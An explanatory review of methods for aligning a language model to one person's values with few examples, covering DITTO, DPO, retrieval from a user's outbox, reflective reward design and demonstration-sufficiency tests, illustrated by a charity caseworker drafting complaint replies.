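# Retrieved and synthetic demonstrations for aligning a model when users cannot supply examples

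## Why alignment to a person needs examples, and why users run short of them

Developers align a large language model by adjusting it so that its answers suit the people who use it. They usually do this once for everybody, using feedback pooled from many people. This works when people broadly agree on what a good answer is, but less well for advice or correspondence, where a good answer depends on who is asking.

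Interactive value alignment is the attempt to close that gap for one person, the target user, by fitting a model to their values through exchanges with them, such as examples, edits, choices and answers to questions. In the simplest exchange, the user gives the model a demonstration, which is a prompt paired with a response that shows how the model should answer it. Most people can write only a few, so the rest have to come from somewhere else. A substitute demonstration is any demonstration that stands in for one the target user wrote or approved for the purpose.

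Suppose a caseworker at a small charity wants a model to draft her replies to complaints. She believes a reply should tell people the truth about what went wrong before it says anything soothing. She has two replies she is proud of, each with the complaint that prompted it. These are her seed examples, the few genuine demonstrations from which a system can retrieve or generate more. She also has 300 old emails, some written more hastily than others and none meant as examples, and a short written description of what she wants. This description is a simple user profile, a written summary of a person's preferences that the person supplies or a program infers from records.

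### Telling a model what one wants

She could instruct the model to be candid first and then reassure. She could write a principle, a broader rule meant to hold across tasks, such as "never leave a client with a false picture of their case". Or she could mark the better of two replies the model drafts to the same prompt, which produces a preference pair. A demonstration contains a finished response. The instruction doesn't specify how candid to be or whether the apology goes before or after the bad news, but her two good replies show both, at least for the two complaints they address.

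Examples, like descriptions, leave some of a person's preferences unspecified. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of a reader who says he likes tennis articles. He may follow the professional circuit or want to improve his own serve, and a handful of sample articles would not reveal whether he also enjoys tennis satire.

The direct comparisons between examples and the alternatives are small and concern writing style. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, asked 16 people to steer GPT-4, then a leading model, in writing emails, and to judge the results without knowing which method had produced them. With no steering, GPT-4's emails won 27.3% of their comparisons. With a prompt that the participant had written and refined, they won 46.9%, and with four of the participant's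 own emails in the prompt as examples, 51.6%. With 16 people, the difference between the last two results is too small to be reliable. But the participants' own prompts did no better than four examples, even though many of the participants were doctoral students who already knew how to prompt a model.

Judging two drafts is easier than writing one, as Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) noted in their survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, but training on preferences can take many pairs. One of Shaikh's team wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on pairs from the unmodified model never matched training on the four demonstrations, and 500 pairs were not enough even when they came from a version already fine-tuned on those demonstrations. Shaikh and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the drafts, because a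 preference between two drafts provides very little training signal if neither resembles what the person would write. The test involved one person and one model, so the result is only suggestive.

For values, the better evidence comes from ratings rather than written replies. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model (Gemma 2, from 2024) could predict some of a person's survey answers, moral judgments and judgments of offensive text from their other answers, a written value profile or demographic facts. Past answers generally predicted best. The value profile, which another model had inferred from those answers, kept over 70% of their usable information. Demographic facts mostly did worse, except on a survey of American opinion, where party affiliation was highly predictive. On this evidence, the caseworker's description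 is well worth having, but her examples probably contain information it leaves out.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that examples are tied to the situations that produced them, while a person's values carry over to new situations. Their system takes a user's scores on a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, picks the two values most relevant to the request, and names only those in the prompt. This worked better than prompting with demographic information or with the whole profile. But they did not compare it with a model that had seen the user's own examples, and a language model wrote the test scenarios. Sorensen's raters faced new questions, but of the same kind as the old ones. So we don't know from either study what happens when letters about missed appointments have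 to guide a reply about a data leak. For now, the caseworker should keep both the letters and the description.

### What a system does with examples

In-context learning means steering a model by placing demonstrations in its prompt, without changing its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, describe the usual layout as a series of queries, each followed by its answer, and then the new query with its answer left blank. The caseworker's prompt would hold her two old complaints, each followed by her reply, and then this morning's complaint. The model continues the pattern, but goes back to answering as it did before once the examples are removed.

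Embedding similarity search is the common way to choose which of 300 emails go into the prompt. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the search returns the stored texts whose lists are closest to the query's. Real embeddings use hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose each text gets only two. The query, a complaint about an unreturned call, becomes (0.9, 0.2), an old email apologising for a missed call becomes (0.8, 0.3), and an email about the office party becomes (0.1, 0.9). A standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. The apology scores 0.99 and the party email 0.32, so the apology goes into the prompt.

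Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the demonstrated responses. Suppose one of her good replies opens "We lost your form", and before training the model would answer that complaint with the same opening one time in a thousand. Training raises that probability, word by word, in the hope that the model will also open more plainly when it answers other complaints. Shaikh and colleagues say the method normally requires around a thousand samples, and Yao and colleagues report that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, used demonstrations for 13,000 instructions.

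Fine-tuning on demonstrations only pushes the good reply up. Learning from preference pairs also pushes the worse reply down. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, the model in training usually starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. Let $g$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the better reply, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it, and let $b$ be the same ratio for the worse reply. Training reduces this loss:

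$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{g}{b}\right)$$

The loss falls as the better reply gains probability relative to the worse one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that shift counts. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If the caseworker has marked a candid reply as better than an evasive one, and training doubles the probability of the candid reply and halves that of the evasive one, then with $\alpha = 1$ the bracket becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ returns 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

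### Why the examples run out

Writing examples takes effort, even with a draft to start from. Participants in the email study could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they still changed nearly half of it. The researchers asked each participant for only four emails, to imitate someone willing to make a minimal effort. In experiments with 388 people and the 2023 version of GPT-4, Li and colleagues found that writing even a paragraph about one's preferences was generally more demanding than labelling cases or answering yes-or-no questions.

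People also fail to foresee the cases that matter. One of Li's participants wrote that a website should accept email addresses ending in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted an address ending in .edu. In that task, the model's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written prompts than with no information, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may be noise.

Some tasks are beyond the user's own skill, which Yao and colleagues list, along with the cost of labour, as a general limit on demonstrations. The caseworker knows how to break bad news, but she might not be able to write a good reply to a complaint that depends on a point of housing law. A colleague who started last week has no past replies to use as examples, which researchers call the cold-start problem. It would matter less if new users stated their preferences at the outset, but they rarely do, according to *Cold-Start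 Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Of the reasons users run short of examples, the hardest to overcome with more effort is that values are partly tacit: they guide what people do without people being able to say what they are. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty among 12 researchers. For two weeks, the participants kept a diary of moments when a language model's answer did not fit the situation. Then, in workshops of about three hours, they tried to work out why each moment mattered and which value was at stake. Values were rarely explicit and became visible when something broke down or felt wrong. One participant, planning a study that involved people in distress, was advised that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would betray the study's approach. Objecting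 to that advice on reading it is much easier than writing down beforehand the rule it breaks.

Participants in Arzberger and colleagues' study often struggled to connect a bad answer to a value, even with a definition, examples and a facilitator in the room. The researchers partly attribute this to their deliberately broad definition of misalignment. The sample was small and came through the team's academic contacts. But these participants explain themselves in writing for a living, so there is little reason to expect a busy caseworker to find the task easier. One participant also had no interest in learning how to prompt better.

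### Format, style and value

An example can convey format, style, positions and values together, while a substitute may convey only one of them. Format is the arrangement of parts, and style is the manner of writing. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) separates style, which covers tone, structure and habits of explanation, from a writer's positions, which include ethical and political commitments. A value here is a priority that decides between two good things when they conflict.

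Suppose Dan Reid writes to the charity. It promised to visit his mother within two weeks to help with a benefits claim, five weeks have gone by, and nobody has come. The caseworker finds that a colleague misfiled the request and that the delay has cost his mother a month's payment. Her own letters start with a reference number and end with a dated next step, and she writes in short, friendly sentences. A form letter might run:

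> Ref 4417
>
> Dear Sir or Madam,
>
> Thank you for contacting us. We apologise for any inconvenience. Waiting times may vary during busy periods. The next step is a home visit on 14 May.

A warm reply:

> Ref 4417. Hi Dan, I'm so sorry you've both had this worry. Your mum matters to us, and I'll look after this myself. We'll go through her claim properly when I'm there. Next step: I'll visit on 14 May.

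And a candid one:

> Dear Mr Reid, We mislaid your request. Our error has cost your mother one month's payment, which we cannot recover. I regret this. I shall visit her on 14 May to complete the claim.

The form letter matches only her format. The warm reply matches her format and voice, but it puts off telling Dan about the lost payment until the visit. The candid reply sounds like a solicitor and omits the reference number, but it is the only one that does what she cares about most.

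The warm reply is reasonable too, since plenty of considerate people would rather break news about money face to face. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their 1,501 test scenarios on this pattern, each with two short replies that express different values and that a reasonable person could defend. They also found such a conflict in 25% of requests for personal advice in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

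The warm reply is also the dangerous example, because it looks right. Shaikh and colleagues scored their main benchmark by asking GPT-4 which of two texts was closer to a sample of the author's writing. The warm reply would probably beat the candid one on a test like that, and a model trained on a hundred such letters would sound just like the caseworker while putting comfort first.

### Where substitutes come from

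The nearest source is the user's own records, here the 300 old emails. The web and public datasets contain replies that strangers wrote to other complaints. Other people, such as a colleague with similar priorities, can share their examples. A teacher model, usually a stronger external one, can write new examples for the model the user wants to align.

A retrieved demonstration is one that a search finds in a store of existing text. A pseudo-demonstration is one in which a machine produced the response or its pairing with the prompt. Some demonstrations are both. For example, if the caseworker's outbox holds her reply but the complaint is missing, a model might invent a complaint to match. The reply is still in her words, but the model produced the pairing.

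Whichever source she uses, she should judge the result on held-out examples, which are genuine examples of hers kept out of retrieval, generation and training. She has two good replies, so holding one back leaves her only one to work from.

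## What a handful of real examples achieves

It makes sense to find out how much real demonstrations can achieve before looking for substitutes. Researchers have moved models noticeably towards people's writing styles with only four to seven texts each, so even two letters may be useful. A short conversation with the user can bring out more.

### How DITTO works

A model that trains for long on two letters tends to memorise them. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, to get more out of the same few texts. DITTO assumes that the user's text is better than anything the model writes, so each model draft makes a new preference pair, with the user's text as the better response, without anyone having to label it.

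DITTO begins with brief supervised fine-tuning. The caseworker's model would train on her two letters and stop early, while it can still write something else. Then it drafts replies to the same two complaints, say ten to each. These 20 drafts, batch $B_0$, go below her letters in a ranking. After some training on that ranking the model drafts again, and the new batch, $B_1$, goes between her letters and the old drafts. With $E$ standing for her letters and $B_t$ for the latest batch, the full ranking, best first, is:

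$$E \succeq B_t \succeq B_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq B_0$$

Each training step uses a mix of comparisons from this ranking. In 70% of them, one of her letters is ranked above a draft from the current round. In 20%, one of her letters is ranked above a draft from an earlier round, and in the other 10%, a later draft is ranked above an earlier one. Without the older drafts, training would discourage only the model's latest kind of mistake. The comparisons between drafts assume that the model improves from round to round. It tended to, but this isn't guaranteed.

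The update uses the DPO loss from the previous section, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{g}{b}\right)\right]$$

As before, $g$ and $b$ are the probability ratios for the better and the worse reply. DITTO uses the briefly fine-tuned model as the reference model for both ratios and keeps it fixed.

In the experiments $\alpha$ was 0.05, so doubling the letter's probability and halving the draft's only lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.66. To lower it to 0.22, $g/b$ has to reach about a trillion. Small changes to each word are enough to do this, because the probability of a letter is the product of the probabilities of all its words. If her letter and the draft are each 200 words long, each of her words has to become about 7% more likely and each of the draft's words about 7% less likely. Training ran for 40 updates of about 24 comparisons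 each, with fresh drafts every ten updates, so seven texts produced nearly a thousand comparisons.

All of this assumes the ranking is right. The user's texts only need to be better than the drafts on average, so training will sometimes push down a draft that was better than her letter. The assumption is much less safe when somebody else wrote the examples. Shaikh and colleagues also adapt a theorem showing that the trained model can do better than the demonstrations by the user's standard. Roughly, this happens when the ideal model would outscore her letters and the trained model ends up closer to that ideal than to the reference model. Nobody can check these conditions for a real person, though, because that would require already knowing the standard that the examples are supposed to reveal.

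### What DITTO gains, and on what

Shaikh and colleagues ran their main tests on 20 authors from two public collections, with seven training texts per author. Ten were students writing emails and blog posts on controversial topics (CMCC), and ten were journalists writing news (CCAT). Every method except the GPT-4 baselines started from Mistral 7B. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and a method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. The last column of the table adds the methods trained on Mistral 7B to the earlier results from the email study, which the participants judged.

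| Method | Students (CMCC) | Journalists (CCAT) | Email study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples (zero-shot) | 31.89% | 19.35% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, user's own written prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt (few-shot) | 63.89% | 53.70% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, examples in the prompt | 46.89% | 40.37% | – |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the examples | 56.78% | 73.89% | 55.5% |
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 71.67% | 82.50% | 68.8% |

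DITTO came first in every column. Its lead over few-shot GPT-4 on the students' texts was not statistically significant, but in the email study it beat every other method by a significant margin.

Plain fine-tuning's results varied widely between authors, which the averages don't show. On the students' texts, it won 86% of its comparisons for one author and 18% for another, while DITTO's win rates ranged from 58% to 82%. Someone who trains a single model and has to use it might care more about this variation than about the average.

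These are results about style, from models of 2023 and 2024. One author's training texts included an essay on legalising marijuana in Denver, and a test prompt asked whether the Catholic Church should adapt to the 21st century. GPT-4 judged whether the answer resembled the author's writing. Nobody scored separately whether it took the side the author would have taken. The judge was fallible even on style: given two human texts on the same topic, it picked the right author about 82% of the time. (Model judges also have biases of their own.)

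The email study offers a small hint that DITTO can teach a model more than style. A participant rewrote a gushing GPT-4 request for mentorship so that it asked one practical question about which faculty members were taking students that summer. On a new task, the DITTO model wrote an email asking which programmes were still open and when their deadlines were. It seems to have picked up a preference for getting to the point, as well as some phrasing. But this is a single example, and the researchers chose it.

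Preference training can change what a model recommends as well as how it writes. Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, trained models on pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviours in 22 Arab countries. DPO raised one 8-billion-parameter model's English score for cultural appropriateness from 3.23 to 3.78 out of 5, according to a model judge. But the training used 31,060 pairs and concerned national norms, so we can infer little from it about two letters from one caseworker.

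### How many examples, and which ones

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of DITTO one at a time on the students' texts, where the full method scored 70.1% in this comparison. Drafting only once, at the start, lowered the score to 57.3%. Dropping the comparisons with older drafts lowered it to 63.6%, while dropping those between drafts hardly mattered (68.1%). Updating the reference model during training hurt most, lowering the score to 45.8%, probably through overfitting. More rounds helped up to a point, but beyond six the results got worse.

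The first few examples mattered most. Compared with training on one text, two texts improved the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and all seven by 15.4%. The third text added about seven points, and the next four together added half that. The caseworker, who has two letters, should therefore still gain noticeably from a third, at least in style.

It may also matter how cohesive the examples are. The researchers had a language model score the cohesiveness of each author's texts from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with DITTO's gain over few-shot prompting. The correlation was 0.42, which is suggestive but would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance even if the analysis included all 20 authors. Two letters about missed appointments make a cohesive pair that is easy to imitate, but a letter about a missed appointment and one about a data leak reveal more about what the writer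 cares about across her work. Shaikh and colleagues suggest sorting a person's texts into groups and training on each group separately, which only helps someone who has plenty of texts.

DITTO took 15 minutes to train on seven texts, while plain fine-tuning took two minutes. Training also made the model worse at programming. For one author, its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 31% to 13%, and DITTO models sometimes replied that they had no idea how to write code. DITTO stores its changes in a small add-on that a program can switch on or off, and using the original model to choose which tasks needed the add-on brought the success rate back to 31%. The caseworker could use the add-on only for complaints.

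### The same examples in a stronger model

A later test changes the practical advice, because larger models that had the examples only in their prompts often beat DITTO on Mistral 7B. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared them on the same two collections, again with seven training texts per author. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, beat DITTO in 74.0% of comparisons on the students' texts and 86.5% on the journalists'. GPT-4o won 42.5% and 76.5%.

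The prompted models were much stronger than Mistral 7B, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. Cho and colleagues also kept only the authors whom their judge could identify most reliably, and both collections are old and public, so the larger models may have seen some of the texts in training. Hyundong Cho worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication either. Still, the caseworker needs good drafts, and by 2025 putting her letters into the prompt of a strong model was a sensible first thing to try, since it takes no training.

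Cho and colleagues then got better results from the same seven texts. Their method has the model answer one of the author's prompts, compare its attempt with what the author wrote, and explain the differences in style. The failed attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt next to the real text. With Claude 3 Sonnet, this raised the win rates against DITTO to 79.5% and 91.5%, and the explanations accounted for up to 77% of the gain over plain examples. The outputs also won 54.5% and 57.0% of comparisons against the authors' own writing. Since a model's text is unlikely to be more like the author than the author's own writing, this result casts some doubt on the judge. Once again, the test measured only style.

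### Getting more from the user

If the drafts still aren't right, the easiest source of further examples is the caseworker herself. She may not want to write a third letter from scratch, but she can say what is wrong with a draft. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system built on this idea, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, which took people 16 to 18 minutes on average.

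The user starts by naming a value, such as respect. The system groups similar cases from a large pool and shows the most typical case from each group, so that a few cases cover a wide range. For each case, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the behaviour fits the value. A language model then guesses what the user is basing these judgements on and suggests other things to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the system, gives the example of an agent picking apples. The model's output notes that the user seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. Users who change their minds can go back and explain the first cases again.

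For the caseworker, the cases would be draft replies to different kinds of complaints. After four, the model might suggest that she approves of replies that admit the mistake in the first sentence, and ask whether it matters that the client is in distress, or that the charity hasn't yet established what happened. She may never have considered that last question.

Next, the system looks for the cases it is least sure about. The language model reads the conversation so far and gives each remaining case a probability $p_1$ of fitting the value and $p_0$ of not fitting it. Its uncertainty is:

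$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

A draft with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.90, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02. The system asks the user about the first draft, adds their explanation to the conversation, and repeats this until no case is very uncertain. The language model, with the whole conversation in its prompt, then serves as a reward function, scoring a new case 1 if it fits the user's value and 0 if it doesn't. The caseworker could use this reward function to reject the evasive letters among ten drafts, but not to write a better one.

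Blair and colleagues ran two studies, which were about values, unlike DITTO's. In the first, 21 people decided whether an apple-picking agent behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. After a reflective dialogue, they labelled 50 new cases, 20 of which served as the test set. The system predicted their labels with 68% accuracy, adjusted so that guessing would score 50%. A version without the dialogue reached 59%. Small neural networks, each trained on 30 of one person's labels, also reached 59%, although the system had used only four cases per person. A network trained on everybody's labels together got 48%, no better than guessing, because people meant such different things by respect. Participants used 12 different criteria between them, and only one pair used the same set.

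The second study had nine people and used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. The system reached 65%, against 53% without reflection. This time, small networks with 30 labels from each person did far better, at 79%. They probably also took less of each person's time. Labelling 50 dilemmas took just under 12 minutes, so 30 would take about seven, while the conversation took more than 18. But the networks had an advantage that the caseworker's model wouldn't have, because the researchers had described every dilemma as a list of 26 numbers and no such list exists for letters.

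It isn't clear how much of the gain came from reflection. According to Blair and colleagues in 2024, the version without reflection used only what people said before the reflective questions, so it also missed the later, carefully chosen cases. The 2025 paper describes the comparison differently, and the two papers don't name the same language model. The test labels also came after the conversation, which had changed some people's idea of respect. That change may be good if they thought harder about it, but a suggestible user could adopt criteria that a language model proposed.

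Criticising drafts suits users who can't list their values in advance. If a user corrects a draft and approves the result, that result is a new, genuine demonstration rather than a substitute for one.

### Testing whether the examples suffice

At some point she will have given enough examples. For small decision problems, there is a precise way to tell when. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked on robots that learn from demonstrations without knowing the reward function behind them. Several reward functions can usually explain the same demonstrations, so the robot keeps all of them in play and gives each a probability:

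$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

$P(R)$ is how plausible the reward function $R$ was to begin with. $P(D \mid R)$ is high if the demonstrated choices $D$ look good under $R$ compared with the alternatives. The robot then works out how much it would lose by acting on its best guess if some other $R$ were true:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{V^{\text{best}}_R - V^{\text{robot}}_R}{V^{\text{best}}_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

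The $V$ terms are the expected total rewards under $R$ for the best possible behaviour, the robot's behaviour and random behaviour. A regret of 0 means the robot does as well as the best possible behaviour, and 1 means it does no better than random behaviour.

Suppose the caseworker's system only ever chooses between a candid reply and a comforting one. Her two letters manage to be both, so they leave some doubt about which she would give up. The program draws 1,000 reward functions according to their probabilities. In 900 of them candour matters more, and in 100 comfort does. Its best guess is to be candid every time. That has a regret of 0 under the 900, and of 2 under the 100, because always choosing wrongly loses twice as much as tossing a coin. To be 95% confident, the program sorts the regrets from low to high and looks at the 950th, which is 2. With a limit of 0.3, it needs more examples.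 She then adds a letter in which she told the truth at the expense of comfort, and now only 20 draws in 1,000 favour comfort. The 950th regret is 0, and the program stops asking. (In practice it reads off a slightly higher place, about the 961st, to allow for luck in the draws.)

In a grid of 25 squares, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. One older guarantee for problems of this kind required 1.6 million demonstrations to reduce regret to 0.1. Trinh and colleagues also had 11 people teach a simulated robot. It stopped asking after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the grid's squares, and in 25% of the situations in a driving game, where two simpler stopping rules needed 45% to 69%. People rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

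This method is much harder to apply to letters. The robot started with a list of the features that could matter, and the method assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of them. For letters, a list that included candour and comfort but omitted confidentiality would produce a confident bound that doesn't account for data leaks. The calculation also needs the best possible behaviour under every sampled reward function, which a computer can find on a small grid but not among all the letters anyone could write. Random behaviour is also a poor baseline for text, because it produces gibberish, and even the warm, evasive reply to Dan Reid looks almost perfect by comparison.

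The simpler stopping rules do carry over to text, along with their faults. One stops when new examples no longer change the behaviour. In the experiments it often stopped too early, and Trinh and colleagues point out that the latest demonstrations may have just repeated earlier ones. A third letter about a missed appointment could easily cause the same mistake. The other rule sets aside some demonstrations and stops when the robot's choices match them. This was about as accurate as the Bayesian test, but the caseworker has only two examples, which leaves few to set aside.

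### When to look for substitutes

Substitutes for the user's own examples are worth looking for when a strong model still gets some kind of case wrong with about four varied user examples in its prompt, and the user can't easily supply an example of that kind. The number four comes from experiments on style. Teaching a model the user's values may well take more examples, because an example reveals a priority only if it contains a conflict between values, and there are many kinds of conflict.

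The caseworker should start by putting her two letters and her description into the prompt of the best model her charity can use. Then she could have it draft replies to six old complaints where the truth was awkward, such as a lost form, a leaked address or a rude volunteer, and read the drafts. Suppose four are fine and two bury the bad news under sympathy. Once she corrects those two, she has four real examples, and the new ones cover the cases the model got wrong.

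If the next few drafts are good, she can stop without searching for or generating any examples. But the replies on housing law may still be vague, and she may not know enough law to correct them. Or her charity may insist on a small model that runs on its own computers and doesn't learn well from examples in a prompt, so it needs fine-tuning on more letters than she will ever write. In either case she needs substitutes, and the easiest place to look is her outbox.

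## Retrieving examples from the user's own history

The caseworker wrote most of the emails in her outbox herself, an advantage no other source of substitute examples has. But in some of the 300 emails she put comfort before candour because she was tired or had copied in a nervous manager. Most of the work is therefore sorting the emails before searching them. Researchers have tested retrieval from personal history on writing style and on routine choices such as film tags, but hardly at all on values, so anyone using it to teach a model their values has to rely more on reasoning than on measurement.

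### Sorting the outbox

The first step is to choose records that resemble the task. Suppose 120 of the 300 emails are about rotas, room bookings and the office party, and the other 180 are letters to clients. Next she removes the letters she didn't write. If 45 are the charity's standard acknowledgement, and a colleague wrote another 15 while covering her inbox, 120 remain. A script can strip the signatures from these and move any quoted complaint into a separate field for later use.

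Only the caseworker can decide which letters she still endorses, because a sent email doesn't show whether she would gladly send it again. At half a minute per letter, reading all 120 takes an hour. Suppose 31 contain no bad news, so they show her voice but not her priorities. In another 41, she soothes the client first and mentions the mistake late or never. She would gladly send the other 48 again. Without this review, the model would have learned the opposite of what she wants from 41 of the 89 letters that bear on her priority.

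Chatbot logs need the same care. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the replies in about 14,000 logged conversations between people and chatbots. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older and weaker models had written some of the replies, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. (The collection favours conversations that contain feedback, so that share is probably higher than usual.)

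To protect her clients, she also replaces names, addresses and case numbers with placeholders, and drops five letters whose stories would identify the client anyway. She holds out six of the remaining 43, leaving 37 for the model to use.

### Writing the request each letter answers

Each letter still needs a prompt. In a technique called reverse instructions, a model reads the finished text and writes a request that could have produced it. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an email assistant of the same name around this technique. They prompt a model to summarize each sent email as an instruction of one to three sentences that includes the relevant information without copying the text.

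The invented requests can be subtly wrong. One volunteer had declined an invitation, saying he was saving time and energy for his administrative work. Llama 3 8B kept his reason, but two other small models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, changed it to "prior commitments". A request like that misstates his reason, and pairing it with his actual reply teaches a model to depart from its instructions.

Reverse-written requests cause a bigger problem when the examples are meant to teach values. Suppose the request written for one of the caseworker's letters is "Tell the client that we lost his form and that he has missed a payment." That request already includes the decision she cares about, so the letter only shows the model how to phrase it. The prompt should instead contain what the client asked and what the case file showed, but not what to tell him.

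For 25 of her 37 letters, she still has the client's complaint and needs to add only a line of facts. In the other 12 cases she wrote to the client first, for example after finding an error, so a model has to reconstruct the situation from her letter. She reads these 12 reconstructed prompts and corrects three that reveal the decision.

### Choosing letters for a new complaint

A program can index the 37 pairs by computing an embedding of each prompt and storing it with the letter and its date. When a complaint arrives, the program retrieves perhaps four pairs. It could choose them by topic, by date, or by a learned estimate of how much each will help.

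Researchers usually compare these options on LaMP, a benchmark with seven tasks built from people's past records. One task is to write an email's subject line, given the same person's earlier emails and their subject lines. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) gives results for FlanT5-XXL, an old model, with four records in each prompt. BM25 and Contriever both search by topic, BM25 by matching words and Contriever by comparing embeddings. The trained retriever learned from how much each record improved the model's answers. The trained selector tries several retrievers, as well as no history, and picks one option based on the resulting answers.

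| Task | No history | BM25 | Contriever | Most recent | Trained retriever | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.668 | 0.672 |
| News headlines | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.203 |
| Email subjects | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.403 | 0.415 | 0.433 |
| Rewording tweets | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 0.444 | 0.441 | 0.461 |

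The last three rows use ROUGE-1, which measures how much the words in the output overlap with those the person used. For email subjects, having some history mattered far more than which retriever chose it. For tweets, every retriever did slightly worse than using no history. Leaving out the history gave the best or tied-for-best answer on 8.5% to 18.4% of inputs, depending on the task.

Later comparisons don't clearly favor choosing examples by topic or by date. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), the most recent records worked best for Qwen2.5-32B on data about books, films and music, but by a small margin. On one measure for books, they scored 0.340, against 0.333 for both topic methods. *LongLaMP* (2024) gives the usual argument for recency, which is that newer texts better reflect a person's current interests and language. The choice between the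 two topic methods may not matter much either. In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (2023), Contriever was much slower than BM25 and not significantly better on many LaMP tasks.

Learned selection still helps newer models by a few points. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a selector called ENOUGH and tested it with Qwen3.5-9B on six LaMP tasks, leaving out email subjects. With ENOUGH, the model chose the right citation 68.6% of the time, against 63.1% with BM25. Its ROUGE-1 scores, out of 100, were 19.9 against 19.0 on headlines and 53.0 against 49.3 on tweets. The best rival methods came within 1.5 points on all three tasks. ENOUGH adds records one at a time and stops when another wouldn't be worth the extra length, so it sometimes uses none. The caseworker couldn't train such a selector on her own letters,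 because it learns from the records of many users.

She could still borrow the idea behind it. A record can help just because it is a decent example of the task, so Liu and colleagues compare it with similar records from other people:

$$\text{specificity} = [\Delta_{\text{own}}]_+ - \text{average of } [\Delta_{\text{other}}]_+$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is how much the user's record raises the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of what the user actually wrote. $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the same quantity when a matched record from someone else replaces the user's, and $[\;]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero.

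Suppose a new complaint is about a missed visit. The caseworker's old letter about a missed visit scores 0.30, but her colleagues' letters on the subject average 0.26, so only 0.04 is specific to her. Her letter about a lost payment, which stated the loss before apologising, scores 0.25, while her colleagues' letters on that subject average 0.05, so 0.20 is specific to her. Topic search would probably pick the first letter, but this test ranks the second higher. The test measures what is distinctive about her writing rather than what she endorses, so a habit of evasion that none of her colleagues shared would also score well.

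With 37 letters, she can start with a plain topic search and correct the results by hand. Suppose the search returns 40 matches for her first ten complaints and she rejects nine. Each time, the program should ask whether the letter is wrong only for this complaint or for all of them. Six of the nine rejections are of the same two letters, which she no longer likes, so she deletes both and has 35 left.

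### Searching the archive or training on it

Panza fine-tunes a small model on the pairs and also retrieves similar old emails when the user asks for a new one. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested it on the emails of nine people, who had between 150 and 742 each. Fine-tuning matched people's writing much better than retrieval alone. In a separate test, six people trained the system on their own email and rated its drafts from 1 (not useful) to 3 (very useful). The two fine-tuned versions averaged 2.56 and 2.65, and the model with retrieval but no fine-tuning averaged 2.10.

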